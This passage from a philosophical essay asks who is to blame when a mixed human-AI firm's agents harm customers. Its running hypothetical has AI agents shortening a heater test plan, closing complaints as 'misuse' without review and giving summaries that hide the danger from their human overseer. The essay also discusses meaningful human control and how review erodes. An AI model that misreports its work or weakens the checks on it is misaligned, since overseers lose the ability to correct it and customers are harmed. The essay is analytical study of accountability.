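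His condition may also seem to excuse firms for being badly organized. A manufacturer that sends all complaints to a mailbox nobody reads cannot respond to injured customers, and most people would blame it more for that. Storrs-Fox could reply that the manufacturer, like the driver who falls asleep at the wheel, had an earlier chance to use its moral grasp, when its managers set up the mailbox. This reply works less well if AI agents made the arrangement. If the heater firm's agents agreed among themselves to close complaints without a second opinion, the firm may have had no earlier chance to use any human's moral grasp.

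### Why not just blame the humans?

Storrs-Fox uses the British infected blood scandal to argue against blaming only the three people, even if the firm's moral grasp comes entirely from them. The National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk, and the state covered this up. Many individuals were at fault, but each may have been only slightly culpable because they contributed little, worked under pressure or did not understand the whole situation. Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state was fully culpable for the catastrophe.

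Perhaps the tenants could instead blame the firm's humans as a group, leaving out the AI agents. Storrs-Fox doubts that the humans in such a firm usually form a group agent. A company's left-handed employees don't form one, because as a group they have no aims of their own and coordinate only as part of the whole company. That would still be true if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees. Ana, Ben and Chloe are in much the same position. They would come closer to being a group agent if they met every Friday as a safety committee that made its own decisions and kept its own minutes. But that committee would not have shortened the test plan, so the tenants could blame it only for failing to step in.

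Storrs-Fox also claims that mixed groups can help close the responsibility gaps that single AI agents leave. When an AI agent acts as a member of a group, its act is also the group's act, and the group may be responsible for it even though the agent cannot be. He thinks this will often be a reason to require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups.

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to build and sell heaters, then goes on holiday, and the agent picks a dangerous thermostat. He is the only human who might be to blame. If the same agent works for a heater firm with three human members, the firm might also be to blame. But by Storrs-Fox's own condition, the firm is culpable only if its human members were suitably connected to the agent's choice, so having them is not enough to close the responsibility gap.

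The firm could deserve severe blame even though Chloe deserves a mild reproach and the agents deserve none. This may still seem mysterious, but the best explanation is probably that the firm combines what its members have separately. The agents have the information and Chloe has the moral understanding, and a sole trader with both would be badly at fault.

The difficulty is that Chloe, who had the moral understanding, never had the agents' information. If a woman leaves a gas company's warning unopened in a drawer and her house explodes, she is at fault, because she could have read it. If a previous owner had hidden the warning under the floorboards, she would have an excuse, even though it was in her house all along. The heater firm is like the woman who left the warning in a drawer if Chloe could have asked about the complaints and received an accurate answer. But if the agents' summaries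 would have led her to believe that everything was fine, the firm is like the woman whose warning was hidden.

### Agents that somebody designed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every relevant capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, would probably not be responsible, because of where its values came from. They imagine such a robot because critics often name a missing capacity, such as suffering, and engineers then promise to include it in the next model.

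Their argument relies on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann does and would endorse her new life if she thought about it. According to Mele, only Ann is autonomous, although the two are now psychologically alike in all relevant respects.

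Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like Beth. A robot that learns may surprise its makers, but it needs some goal, such as a reward to maximize, before it can start learning. Its makers chose that goal, and the robot cannot give it up.

People don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after some years of bloodshed begins to question what he is doing and ends up a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change itself so thoroughly.

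Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, replies that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Writers on free will have long debated imaginary people designed to act in a certain way. Gudmunsen argues that each of the responses they have developed leaves room for responsible artificial agents, although some make such agents much harder to build. For example, a philosopher who thinks that only present abilities matter could say that Beth is responsible for what she does after the brainwashing. One who thinks that history matters might require that an agent be able to revise the values it started with, which would be hard to engineer but doesn't look impossible.

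Hakli and Mäkelä make a different argument about human groups. They argue that responsibility ultimately rests with the members, because people create a group to serve their own purposes and control its values, and the group can act only through what they intentionally do. They admit that this argument does not fully apply to robots, which can operate without continuous human control. It does not apply to the heater firm either, because the firm's three humans did not create it, and most of what it did about the thermostat, the tests and the complaints involved no intentional act by any human member.

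In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that humans and machines cannot form a hybrid agent that is itself morally responsible. Christian Neuhäuser had suggested that robots could belong to such hybrids and bear part of the responsibility for what they do. Hakli and Mäkelä also claim that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be even partly responsible.

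People have defended shared responsibility between humans and machines in several ways:

- Some point out that the relevant capacities come in degrees, so a machine with a little of them might bear a little responsibility. This might be true of a machine with some moral grasp, but a machine with none would presumably bear none.
- Some argue that there would otherwise be a responsibility gap. But a gap is no more evidence against a machine than it is against List's hurricane.
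- Others regard the machine as an extension of the person who uses it, as a notebook can extend someone's memory. If so, the person may be responsible for more, but this is no reason to blame the notebook.

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues add in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that an AI extension can undermine its user's autonomy and so reduce her responsibility. Chloe's agents may do this if she comes to rely on summaries she cannot check.

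The claim about partial responsibility seems right, but Storrs-Fox can accept it. He blames the whole group rather than dividing the blame between the humans and the machines, and a group can be to blame even if some of its members are not. Hakli and Mäkelä do disagree with him when they deny that hybrid agents can be responsible. But if their reason is that a designed agent is like Beth, they need to explain why the firm's human members cannot help the firm escape its design.

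Courtenage thinks that human members can make an organization blameworthy. He agrees that design resembles secret manipulation, in companies as well as machines, since founders design a company to pursue a goal. But the design does not determine what the company's human members want. For instance, a board whose members have come to care about pollution can rewrite the company's articles. Courtenage holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, so a company with human members remains responsible. A machine may have human users and supervisors, but they are not parts of it. He allows that a future machine with a loose enough design might also be free enough to be responsible.

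Whether the three humans can make the heater firm itself blameworthy depends largely on whether its decisions draw on their will. If the 58 agents always vote alike, the humans never affect the result when all 61 members vote. It is then hard to see how they could free the firm from its design, even though they belong to it. Ana may matter more on Courtenage's view than on Storrs-Fox's, because as a director she could at least try to change the firm's aims.

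### Excused either way

Bhargava and Velasquez think companies escape blame whatever their members have done. They argue that if the people who brought about a company's act are morally responsible for it, the company has an excuse, and that if none of them is responsible, it still doesn't follow that the company is.

The second claim is correct, and List makes the same point with his hurricane example. The first is harder to accept. If two people steal a piano together, the guilt of one doesn't excuse the other. Bhargava and Velasquez cannot reply that one person's guilt leaves no responsibility for the other, since they deny that a bad event comes with a fixed amount of responsibility.

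One possible defense is that a company, like a ventriloquist's dummy, never does anything unless some person chooses to. This is plausible for a company whose owner makes all the decisions, but less so when a procedure produces a decision that every member opposed, as it did in the committee that voted to cut pay. List adds that members are responsible for a group's act only if they had certain roles in it, such as knowingly carrying it out, authorizing it or designing the organization. A clerk who unwittingly passed on the wrong form had none of these roles.

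The first claim hardly applies to the heater firm anyway, because nobody there is more than slightly responsible for the burns. The second applies fully, so tenants who want to blame the firm have to show that it had the capacities that blame requires.

### Replacing the humans one at a time

Suppose the heater firm replaces Ana, then Ben, and finally Chloe with AI agents that do their jobs equally well. In another version, the only human left is a receptionist who greets visitors. The table assumes that the firm meets each philosopher's other conditions. It also assumes that the AI agents lack moral grasp, except in List's row, which leaves open whether they have it.

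| Account | As Ana, Ben and Chloe leave | With only a receptionist |
|---|---|---|
| List | Nothing changes if the firm can still make and act on moral judgements | To blame if the agents can make such judgements without her |
| Collins | The firm can be to blame until Chloe, the last human, leaves | To blame if her role includes feeling remorse for the firm |
| Storrs-Fox | Losing Ana changes little, losing Ben removes a check on flagged decisions, and losing Chloe removes the last link to the heater | Not to blame for the heater |
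| Courtenage | The firm loses a possible source of freedom with each departure | Not to blame, since her will does not affect its decisions about heaters |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | The firm was never to blame | Not to blame |

This exercise supports List less than it first appears to. If the new agents make the same decisions that Ana, Ben and Chloe would have made, the tenants suffer the same burns for the same reasons, and it seems odd that the firm should become innocent. But two employees can make the same decisions for years and still differ in what they would do in a situation nobody foresaw. An agent in Chloe's job that lacks moral grasp may halt the line whenever its instructions say so, yet miss the one case in which it needed to understand why burns matter. The firm then fails List's own condition of moral agency, so for now he may need human members too, even though he does not require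 them in principle.

On Collins's account, the firm could avoid blame for anything it did in the future by dismissing Chloe, its last human member. It would still be to blame for the earlier burns, just as someone who commits a crime and then falls into a permanent coma is still guilty, although he can no longer feel remorse. If the firm dismissed all its humans the day after the fire, the tenants would likewise be left with a guilty firm that could not be sorry.

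The receptionist is a harder case for Collins. Suppose the firm trains her to receive injured customers and apologise on its behalf. Feeling that "we did wrong" might then be part of her role, and she might sincerely feel it. If the agents supply everything else that Collins requires, the whole firm could be blameworthy for a thermostat that the receptionist had never heard of before the tenants arrived. It should not be this easy to make a firm blameworthy. Collins could add that the member's remorse must be able to change what the firm does, but this would bring her account much closer to Storrs-Fox's.

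Storrs-Fox deals with the receptionist better. She has as much moral grasp as anyone, but the firm can use it only in how it treats visitors, not in choosing a thermostat. If she laughed at an injured tenant and sent him away, the firm might be culpable for that. And if a tenant had shown her a scorched heater before the fire, and she could have alerted an agent with the power to stop sales, she would have linked the firm's moral grasp to its products, whatever her job title.

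### Whom blame for the firm would reach

Suppose that Chloe could have learned about the complaints, and that the firm is therefore to blame. The tenants could then get an explanation and an admission of fault that its members could not give as individuals. Chloe had no reasons of her own for shortening the test plan, but the firm did, and she could give those reasons on its behalf and admit that they were bad. The Prime Minister apologised on behalf of the state in much this way over the infected blood scandal, and his apology made sense even though he was not confessing to having treated anyone himself. Chloe could do the same only if the firm's records showed the agents' real reasons for cutting the tests.

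Punishing the firm is less straightforward. Courtenage replies to Sparrow that people punish companies even though a company cannot experience punishment as a person can. He suggests that a boycott translates customers' anger into a form the company can react to. List mentions sanctions against a company's assets or its permission to operate.

A large fine would not hurt the heater firm's AI agents, which have no savings or families. Its owners would lose money, and if the firm closed, Ana, Ben and Chloe would lose their jobs. Punishing the firm can harm these people without blaming them, just as sending a father to prison harms his children without finding them guilty. Still, a judge has reason to prefer penalties that spare bystanders. Owners who profited from the cheaper heater have less reason to complain about losing money than Ben does about losing his wages.

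A more direct worry about Collins's account is that if blame aims at remorse and only members can feel it, the tenants' resentment can make the firm feel remorse only by making somebody like Ben feel awful. Collins would say that Ben feels the firm's remorse, not his own. She mentions the philosopher Carol Rovane's view that the parts of someone's life spent acting for a university belong, strictly speaking, to the university. But Ben keeps his memories after work, and Collins accepts that what someone feels on behalf of a group can cause the same feeling in private. In a company with thousands of staff, many people can share the shame, but the receptionist would have to feel all of it, for decisions she took no part in.

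## How much must the human members control?

Storrs-Fox's condition for blaming a mixed group is that it could have applied its members' moral understanding to the act. This does not settle how much control the human members need. Being able to press a button is clearly too little, but if they had to repeat all the agents' work, the agents would be pointless. Writers on autonomous weapons and driverless cars have been looking for a standard between these extremes.

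### Tracking the right reasons

Many governments and campaigners agree that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that policy-makers and engineers lack a detailed account of what this means, and offer one. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if her way of deciding is her own and responds to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia, for example, may be unable to make himself go outside to help an injured stranger, even though he knows he ought to. He has an excuse, because his way of deciding does not respond to a reason he fully accepts.

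Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the way in which people decide and act. They set two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system did back to at least one human who helped to design or operate it.

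They explain tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It never seemed to make a mistake, but it was only detecting snow, which most of the wolf photographs had in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A program that tracked wolves would tell the two animals apart in a wide range of surroundings.

The heater firm's agents made a similar mistake. They blamed overheating complaints on misuse, which would have been correct if customers had been drying laundry on working heaters. But they also blamed misuse when the thermostat was at fault, so their verdict did not depend on the cause. Chloe would have treated a faulty thermostat as a decisive reason to stop selling the heater. Under meaningful human control, that reason would have changed what the firm did, however many agents stood between her and the product.

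A system can meet the tracking condition with no human present when it makes a decision, because the reasons it tracks can be those of a designer or a lawmaker. A firm with no human staff might therefore meet the condition if its agents reliably acted on the reasons behind the safety rules. A human's presence is also not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone in the loop may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters. She may lack information or options, like a worker who presses a button whenever a light goes on. She may also be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can do.

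A system can also be under meaningful human control and do terrible things. If the heater firm's owners wanted to sell heaters they knew were dangerous, and the agents carried this out, the firm would track its owners' reasons very well, and it would be easy to say who was to blame.

The tracing condition extends the familiar point about the driver who falls asleep at the wheel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose plane steers itself away from collisions. He should check beforehand whether its systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and then cannot avoid a collision, responsibility for the collision traces back to that omission. If he did what he could and reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors, it may trace back to them instead. Likewise, Ben should have asked before taking his job whether it would let him stop a dangerous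 product, and whoever designed the job should have asked the same.

These conditions are requirements for a good design. They do not determine who is to blame when an organization fails to meet them, and the heater firm failed at least the first.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that philosophers should stop worrying about responsibility gaps and worry about control instead. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine or an organization did something for which blame is fitting, although there is no human whom anyone can blame for it. Then they argue that this is incoherent:

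1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. So blame cannot be fitting when it is impossible to blame anyone.

This is a good argument against that definition, but it does not rule out gaps in Da Silva's sense, because the tenants can reasonably think that somebody must be seriously to blame for their burns and then learn that nobody is.

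Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to Himmelreich's comparison of a machine with a human who had done the same thing. A machine without moral grasp is more like a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks a lamp. But customers don't rely on toddlers or dogs to test heaters. If a firm put a toddler in charge of its tests, we would want to know who had done that, which is close to the question Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to ask about machines.

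Their replacement concept is the control gap. An agent has one if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap because drink has dulled this ability, so he exposes others to an unacceptable risk even if he gets home safely. A careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not have one. The heater firm would have had a control gap even if no heater had burned anyone, as long as its handling of tests and complaints made its heaters too dangerous.

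Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that there is a duty to prevent or close control gaps. For machines and organizations, this duty falls largely on "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers, managers and regulators, rather than on the "operators" who carry out an organization's decisions. They describe four ways to fulfil it. The first two in the table increase control, and the other two reduce the risk so that less control is needed.

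| Way of closing a control gap | How the heater firm might do it | If a heater still burned someone |
|---|---|---|
| Secure moral agency | Use agents that understand why burns matter and act accordingly | The firm could be to blame, and perhaps the agents too |
| Provide meaningful human control | Send Chloe every overheating complaint with the test records, and give her time to read them | Chloe could deserve serious blame for letting sales continue |
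| Add safety engineering | Fit a fuse that cuts the power when a thermostat sticks | The fuse alone would give nobody at the firm more to answer for |
| Add social control | Sell only models that an independent laboratory has certified | A careless laboratory could be to blame |

As the last column shows, a fuse would have protected the tenants better than Ana, Ben and Chloe did, but it would not have made anyone more responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would accept that, since they think the real problem was the danger all along. They are probably right about future customers, but for tenants already in hospital, the question of who is to blame remains.

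They answer that if an organization has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. The enablers are directly to blame for the gap and indirectly for the harm that results. In one of their examples, a factory's safety officers and managers neglect crucial safety measures, and a machine injures a worker. The people who run the factory from day to day have an excuse, but the safety officers and managers don't.

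This works well for the factory, where it was somebody's job to put the measures in place. In the heater firm, AI agents did some of the enabling, for instance if they agreed that one agent could close complaints alone. The founders and the AI model's developers were enablers too, but they may have taken reasonable care.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that there was no control gap in that case, because they hold that any blameless accident, however terrible, falls within the range of acceptable risk. But then we have to know whether anyone was to blame before we can know whether there was a control gap, so finding one cannot help us decide whom to blame. They could instead set the acceptable risk independently of blame, say at one fire for every million heaters. A firm might then exceed the limit for reasons nobody could have discovered, and there would be a control gap with nobody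 to blame.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, revises the concept again by splitting it in two. An epistemic responsibility gap is difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. The distinction is useful because better records can help with the first problem and better-designed jobs with the second. But complete records might only confirm that no one at the heater firm deserves much blame. Correcting the distribution of control would then help only future customers, and the mismatch Da Silva describes would remain.

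### A limit on dividing up responsibility

Some organizations may give their members so little foresight that no fair way of dividing responsibility among them can work. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, claim to prove this for certain groups of humans and AI agents. They suppose that, for each type of outcome, every member has a share of the responsibility between 0 and 1. They then set four axioms that a legitimate division must satisfy:

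- **Attributability:** a member has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share is no greater than the probability of the outcome given what that member did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem uses two of the paper's four measures of autonomy in AI agents. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent's action falls outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. It is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's, and 1 if knowing the supervisor's beliefs would tell you nothing about the agent's. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two, so an agent with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 has a compound autonomy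 of 0.56.

The theorem also requires a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent. In a loop, each member's output influences the next member, and the last member's output influences the first. Ben is in such a loop if an agent sends him decisions, he refuses some, and the agent then changes what it sends. If the agents never respond to his answers, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply to his review.

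Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and let |C_min| be the number of members in the smallest one. This number counts humans and AI agents alike. In a hospital example that Tibebu and Shemtaga give, a loop of one physician and two AI agents has size 3. The proof runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability nobody else has a share in them.
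2. Each member's view of such an outcome depends on AI agents that act partly on beliefs it cannot see. None of them can therefore give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share exceeds 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if |C_min| × (1 − Λ) is less than 1, which means that Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|.

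| Members in the smallest loop | Threshold for Λ | Largest possible total if Λ = 0.56 | Largest possible total if Λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 1.32 | 0.9 |

With two members and a Λ of 0.56, at least 12% of the responsibility cannot be assigned to either member. A third member could also hold a share, which would raise the limit on their combined share above 1. With ten members, the threshold for Λ is 0.9. One sentence in the preprint suggests that smaller loops put fewer systems over the threshold, but the formula implies that they put more systems over it.

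The result assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a policy aligned with humans and a policy of its own, that members can foresee an outcome to some extent if and only if they affect it, and that the feedback settles into a single stable pattern. Under these assumptions, if at least one loop contains both humans and AI agents and Λ exceeds 1 − 1/|C_min|, no division of responsibility among individual members satisfies all four axioms for every type of outcome. This does not imply that nobody is responsible for anything.

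Much depends on completeness, the axiom that people's shares of responsibility for a harm must add up to 1. It treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided among people, like the dinner bill in Bhargava and Velasquez's objection. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it partly by citing a principle of Roman law that every actionable harm has a defendant. But a harm for which nobody is liable is not actionable, so the principle does not show that someone must answer for every harm. They also consider a weaker axiom, which requires the shares to add up to only some fraction of 1. If that fraction is half, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.667 to 0.833.

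The axioms can also conflict without any AI. Suppose three human workers could each foresee only a 5% chance of a fire. The foreseeability bound then limits their combined shares to 15%, so completeness fails. We would expect the same of any unlikely accident. The example also casts doubt on Tibebu and Shemtaga's further claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, because their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

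The first step of the proof is also questionable. It requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop affects. The preprint argues that outsiders cannot change the rules by which the loop's members act. But an outsider can change what those rules apply to, as Chloe does when she asks for a cheaper heater. Besides, the outcome that the preprint tries to show exists is the loop's own pattern of behaviour, which need not be as harmful as a burn.

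Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the threshold on 3,000 randomly generated groups of five humans and five AI agents. Unassigned responsibility was zero in every group below the threshold and positive in every group above it that contained a suitable loop. But they calculated it from the same formula, so the test was very unlikely to fail. They acknowledge that their experiments check only the model's internal consistency, and that nobody has yet estimated these autonomy scores for working organizations.

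Even when all the axioms can be satisfied, humans may not bear all the responsibility, because AI agents can hold shares. If Ben is in a loop with one agent and Λ is 0.3, a complete division is possible, but his share can be at most 0.7. The agent must hold the rest, although it may lack the moral understanding to deserve blame. If only Ben could hold a share, any autonomy above zero would leave some responsibility unassigned.

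The theorem still helps with Ana's case. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider naming a human overseer who has no effect on the outcome, so that somebody is always responsible on paper. This would satisfy non-vacuity and completeness but violate attributability and the foreseeability bound. They also argue that audits and oversight boards cannot help above the threshold unless they reduce the agents' autonomy, for example by making the agents' beliefs easier for humans to predict.

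Their advice for avoiding the threshold is less helpful. They suggest firms could stop agents from adapting to human reviewers during a decision. This might take Ben out of the loop, so the theorem would no longer apply to his work, but it would not improve his knowledge of thermostats.

### When reviewers get busier

Firms that rely on human review assume that people will do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a medium-sized software company that used AI heavily. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. Programmers submit such changes as "pull requests", which colleagues normally inspect before the code becomes part of the product. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April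 2026.

By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
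| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have handled the extra work mostly through these silent approvals. A reviewer may read a change carefully before approving it silently, but the approval gives nobody else evidence of that.

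The proportion of code changes that reversed earlier ones, a rough sign that something had gone wrong, stayed about the same. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and incidents. The AI reviewers may also have caught problems that the humans no longer looked for. If so, the company may have been just as safe as before, although its human reviewers contributed less to that safety.

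Some evidence also suggests that people reviewed AI-written code more closely when they did review it. After He and colleagues controlled for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. The volume of work probably explains more of the overall decline than any special trust in AI does.

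The study covered one company, whose engineers chose for themselves when to start using AI. It measured how much people reviewed, not how many errors they caught. A firm could measure the errors caught by slipping known mistakes into the work and counting how many its reviewers stopped. If the heater firm planted four bad decisions a day among Ben's 400, it would have twenty results by the end of the week. If he had stopped only three, neither he nor the firm could still call him a serious safeguard.

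### Ben's seventy-two seconds

The software reviewers were engineers who inspected their colleagues' work, and they still fell behind. Ben's position is much worse. Suppose a proper check takes him twenty minutes. In eight hours he could make 24 checks, and he would have to approve the other 376 decisions unread. If he made ten proper checks a day, he would have 43 seconds for each remaining decision. If he picked the ten at random, he would have a 2.5% chance of checking any particular dangerous decision.

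He would do better if he knew which ten to pick, but he has only the agents' summaries to go by. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of using drone swarms in disasters, similarly observes that drone supervisors see information that has already been filtered and ranked, which affects what they can notice. Longo also warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical opportunity to interrupt or disagree.

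More time might not have saved the tenants. If the thermostat came to Ben for approval, he could have spent an hour on it and still found that the part met its specification, because the shortened test plan and the complaints never reached him. Having only 72 seconds would be a good excuse for missing a mistake in what he was given, but his better excuse is that nothing he was given showed the danger.

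Limiting Ben to twenty decisions a day therefore works only if he also receives the test records and any complaints about the product. He would then have 24 minutes for each decision. To keep approving 400 a day, the firm would need twenty reviewers like him and would have to make sure that one of them saw the thermostat, the tests and the complaints together. Otherwise everybody would have a decent excuse, as in the all-human firm.

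### Comparing the three

Control over a decision depends on having information about it, time to think, enough competence to judge it, and the power to stop it. Ana, Ben and Chloe each have some of these.

| | Information | Time | Competence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Little, unless she asks for it | Plenty, since no decision waits for her | Being a registered director does not require her to understand heaters | A formal right to overrule, which the agents' daily work bypasses |
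| Ben | Summaries of the decisions that agents flag | 72 seconds for each decision | Perhaps enough to compare a part with its specification | He can withhold approval, if the agents treat his refusal as final |
| Chloe | Whatever she asks for, if the agents answer accurately | Enough to investigate a product that worries her | She knows the products, but perhaps not how the agents reach their findings | She can halt a whole product line |

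A person needs all four for the same decision. Ben's power to refuse the thermostat is of little use if he doesn't see the complaints, and neither is Ana's free time if she never looks at anything. Chloe's power to halt the line would not have protected anyone if she received the test records but lacked the competence to tell that a new part needed new tests.

Chloe comes closest to having enough control, because she could have obtained what she lacked. The tracking condition suggests asking whether she would have found out in time to stop sales if the complaints had pointed to a faulty thermostat. The complaints did point to one, and she did not find out in time. But she could have told the agents to send her every report of overheating, including those they put down to misuse. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, she is partly an enabler, since she sets the aims that the agents pursue and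 can ask for reports on their work. This supports the stricter view of her failure to ask that Miller's account suggested. How serious that failure was depends on whether she had any reason to doubt the agents.

Ben could not have done the same by working harder. At most he could have complained about his job or resigned. That would have been to his credit, but no one would have learned about the thermostat from it. Ana could have asked questions, as any director should, but without a working power to overrule the agents, she would still have had to persuade Chloe to act.

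The firm could combine these separate powers without hiring anyone. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that an organization can improve human control by coordinating its roles better, so that information reaches the people who need it. Suppose Ana learned enough about heaters to read the original complaints each morning, and Chloe agreed to halt a line whenever Ana reported a possible fire risk. They would have good control over complaints, though not over the choice of parts. If Ana read about a scorched socket and threw the letter away, she would deserve serious blame for the next fire.

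## When do human members only absorb the blame?

If the heater fire reached the newspapers, people would probably blame Ana, Ben or Chloe long before anyone had worked out what they could control. Ana's name is on the register, Ben may have approved the thermostat, and Chloe ran the product line. Newspapers could also print photos of them, which they couldn't do with the AI agents. One of the three could easily be blamed for something that was someone else's fault, or nobody's.

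### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems often absorb the blame when those systems fail, even though they had only limited control over them. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation, because everyone attributes the failure to human error.

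One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and more water drained away. The backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to judge its level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

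The operators could have left the pumps running, but only by distrusting the readings in front of them. The plant's managers had better opportunities to prevent the accident. They had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and chose not to shut down the reactor, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers could have provided a proper gauge. Yet two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error, which in practice meant the operators. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the incident minor if people had not failed. The operators did make things worse, so it was reasonable to criticise them, but much less reasonable to criticise only them.

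Calling the operators scapegoats usually suggests that somebody picked them out to protect himself. Elish thinks a moral crumple zone is more than this, because the way people set up a system can direct blame at the operators without anyone intending it. For example, an autopilot counts as working correctly under American certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Similarly, if the heater firm counted an agent's work as correct whenever the agent had flagged the decision for Ben, every bad decision he approved would be his mistake by definition.

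Sometimes the operator escapes blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had typed in commands wrongly, and the machine then indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so they gave another. The lawsuits were still against the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians' only sign of the malfunction was their patients' pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. She expects moral crumple zones mostly right after a highly publicised accident. If so, Ben would be safer from unfair blame if news of the fire first came from an investigator's report rather than a photograph of the burned flat with his signature beside it.

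### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed what happened.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only soften a crash, so it relied on Vasquez to intervene. She had looked down about six seconds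 before the impact, looked up again about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The backup driver's phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

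| | What they could have done | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watched the road and braked | She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Kept a second operator in the car, left the manufacturer's emergency braking on, and checked its recordings of operators | It settled with Herzberg's family and lost permission to test in Arizona, but prosecutors declined to charge it |
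| Arizona's transport department | Examined safety plans before allowing tests | The NTSB criticised its oversight |

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez could have seen the danger by looking up. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. But Vasquez had to respond instantly only because she had been looking away.

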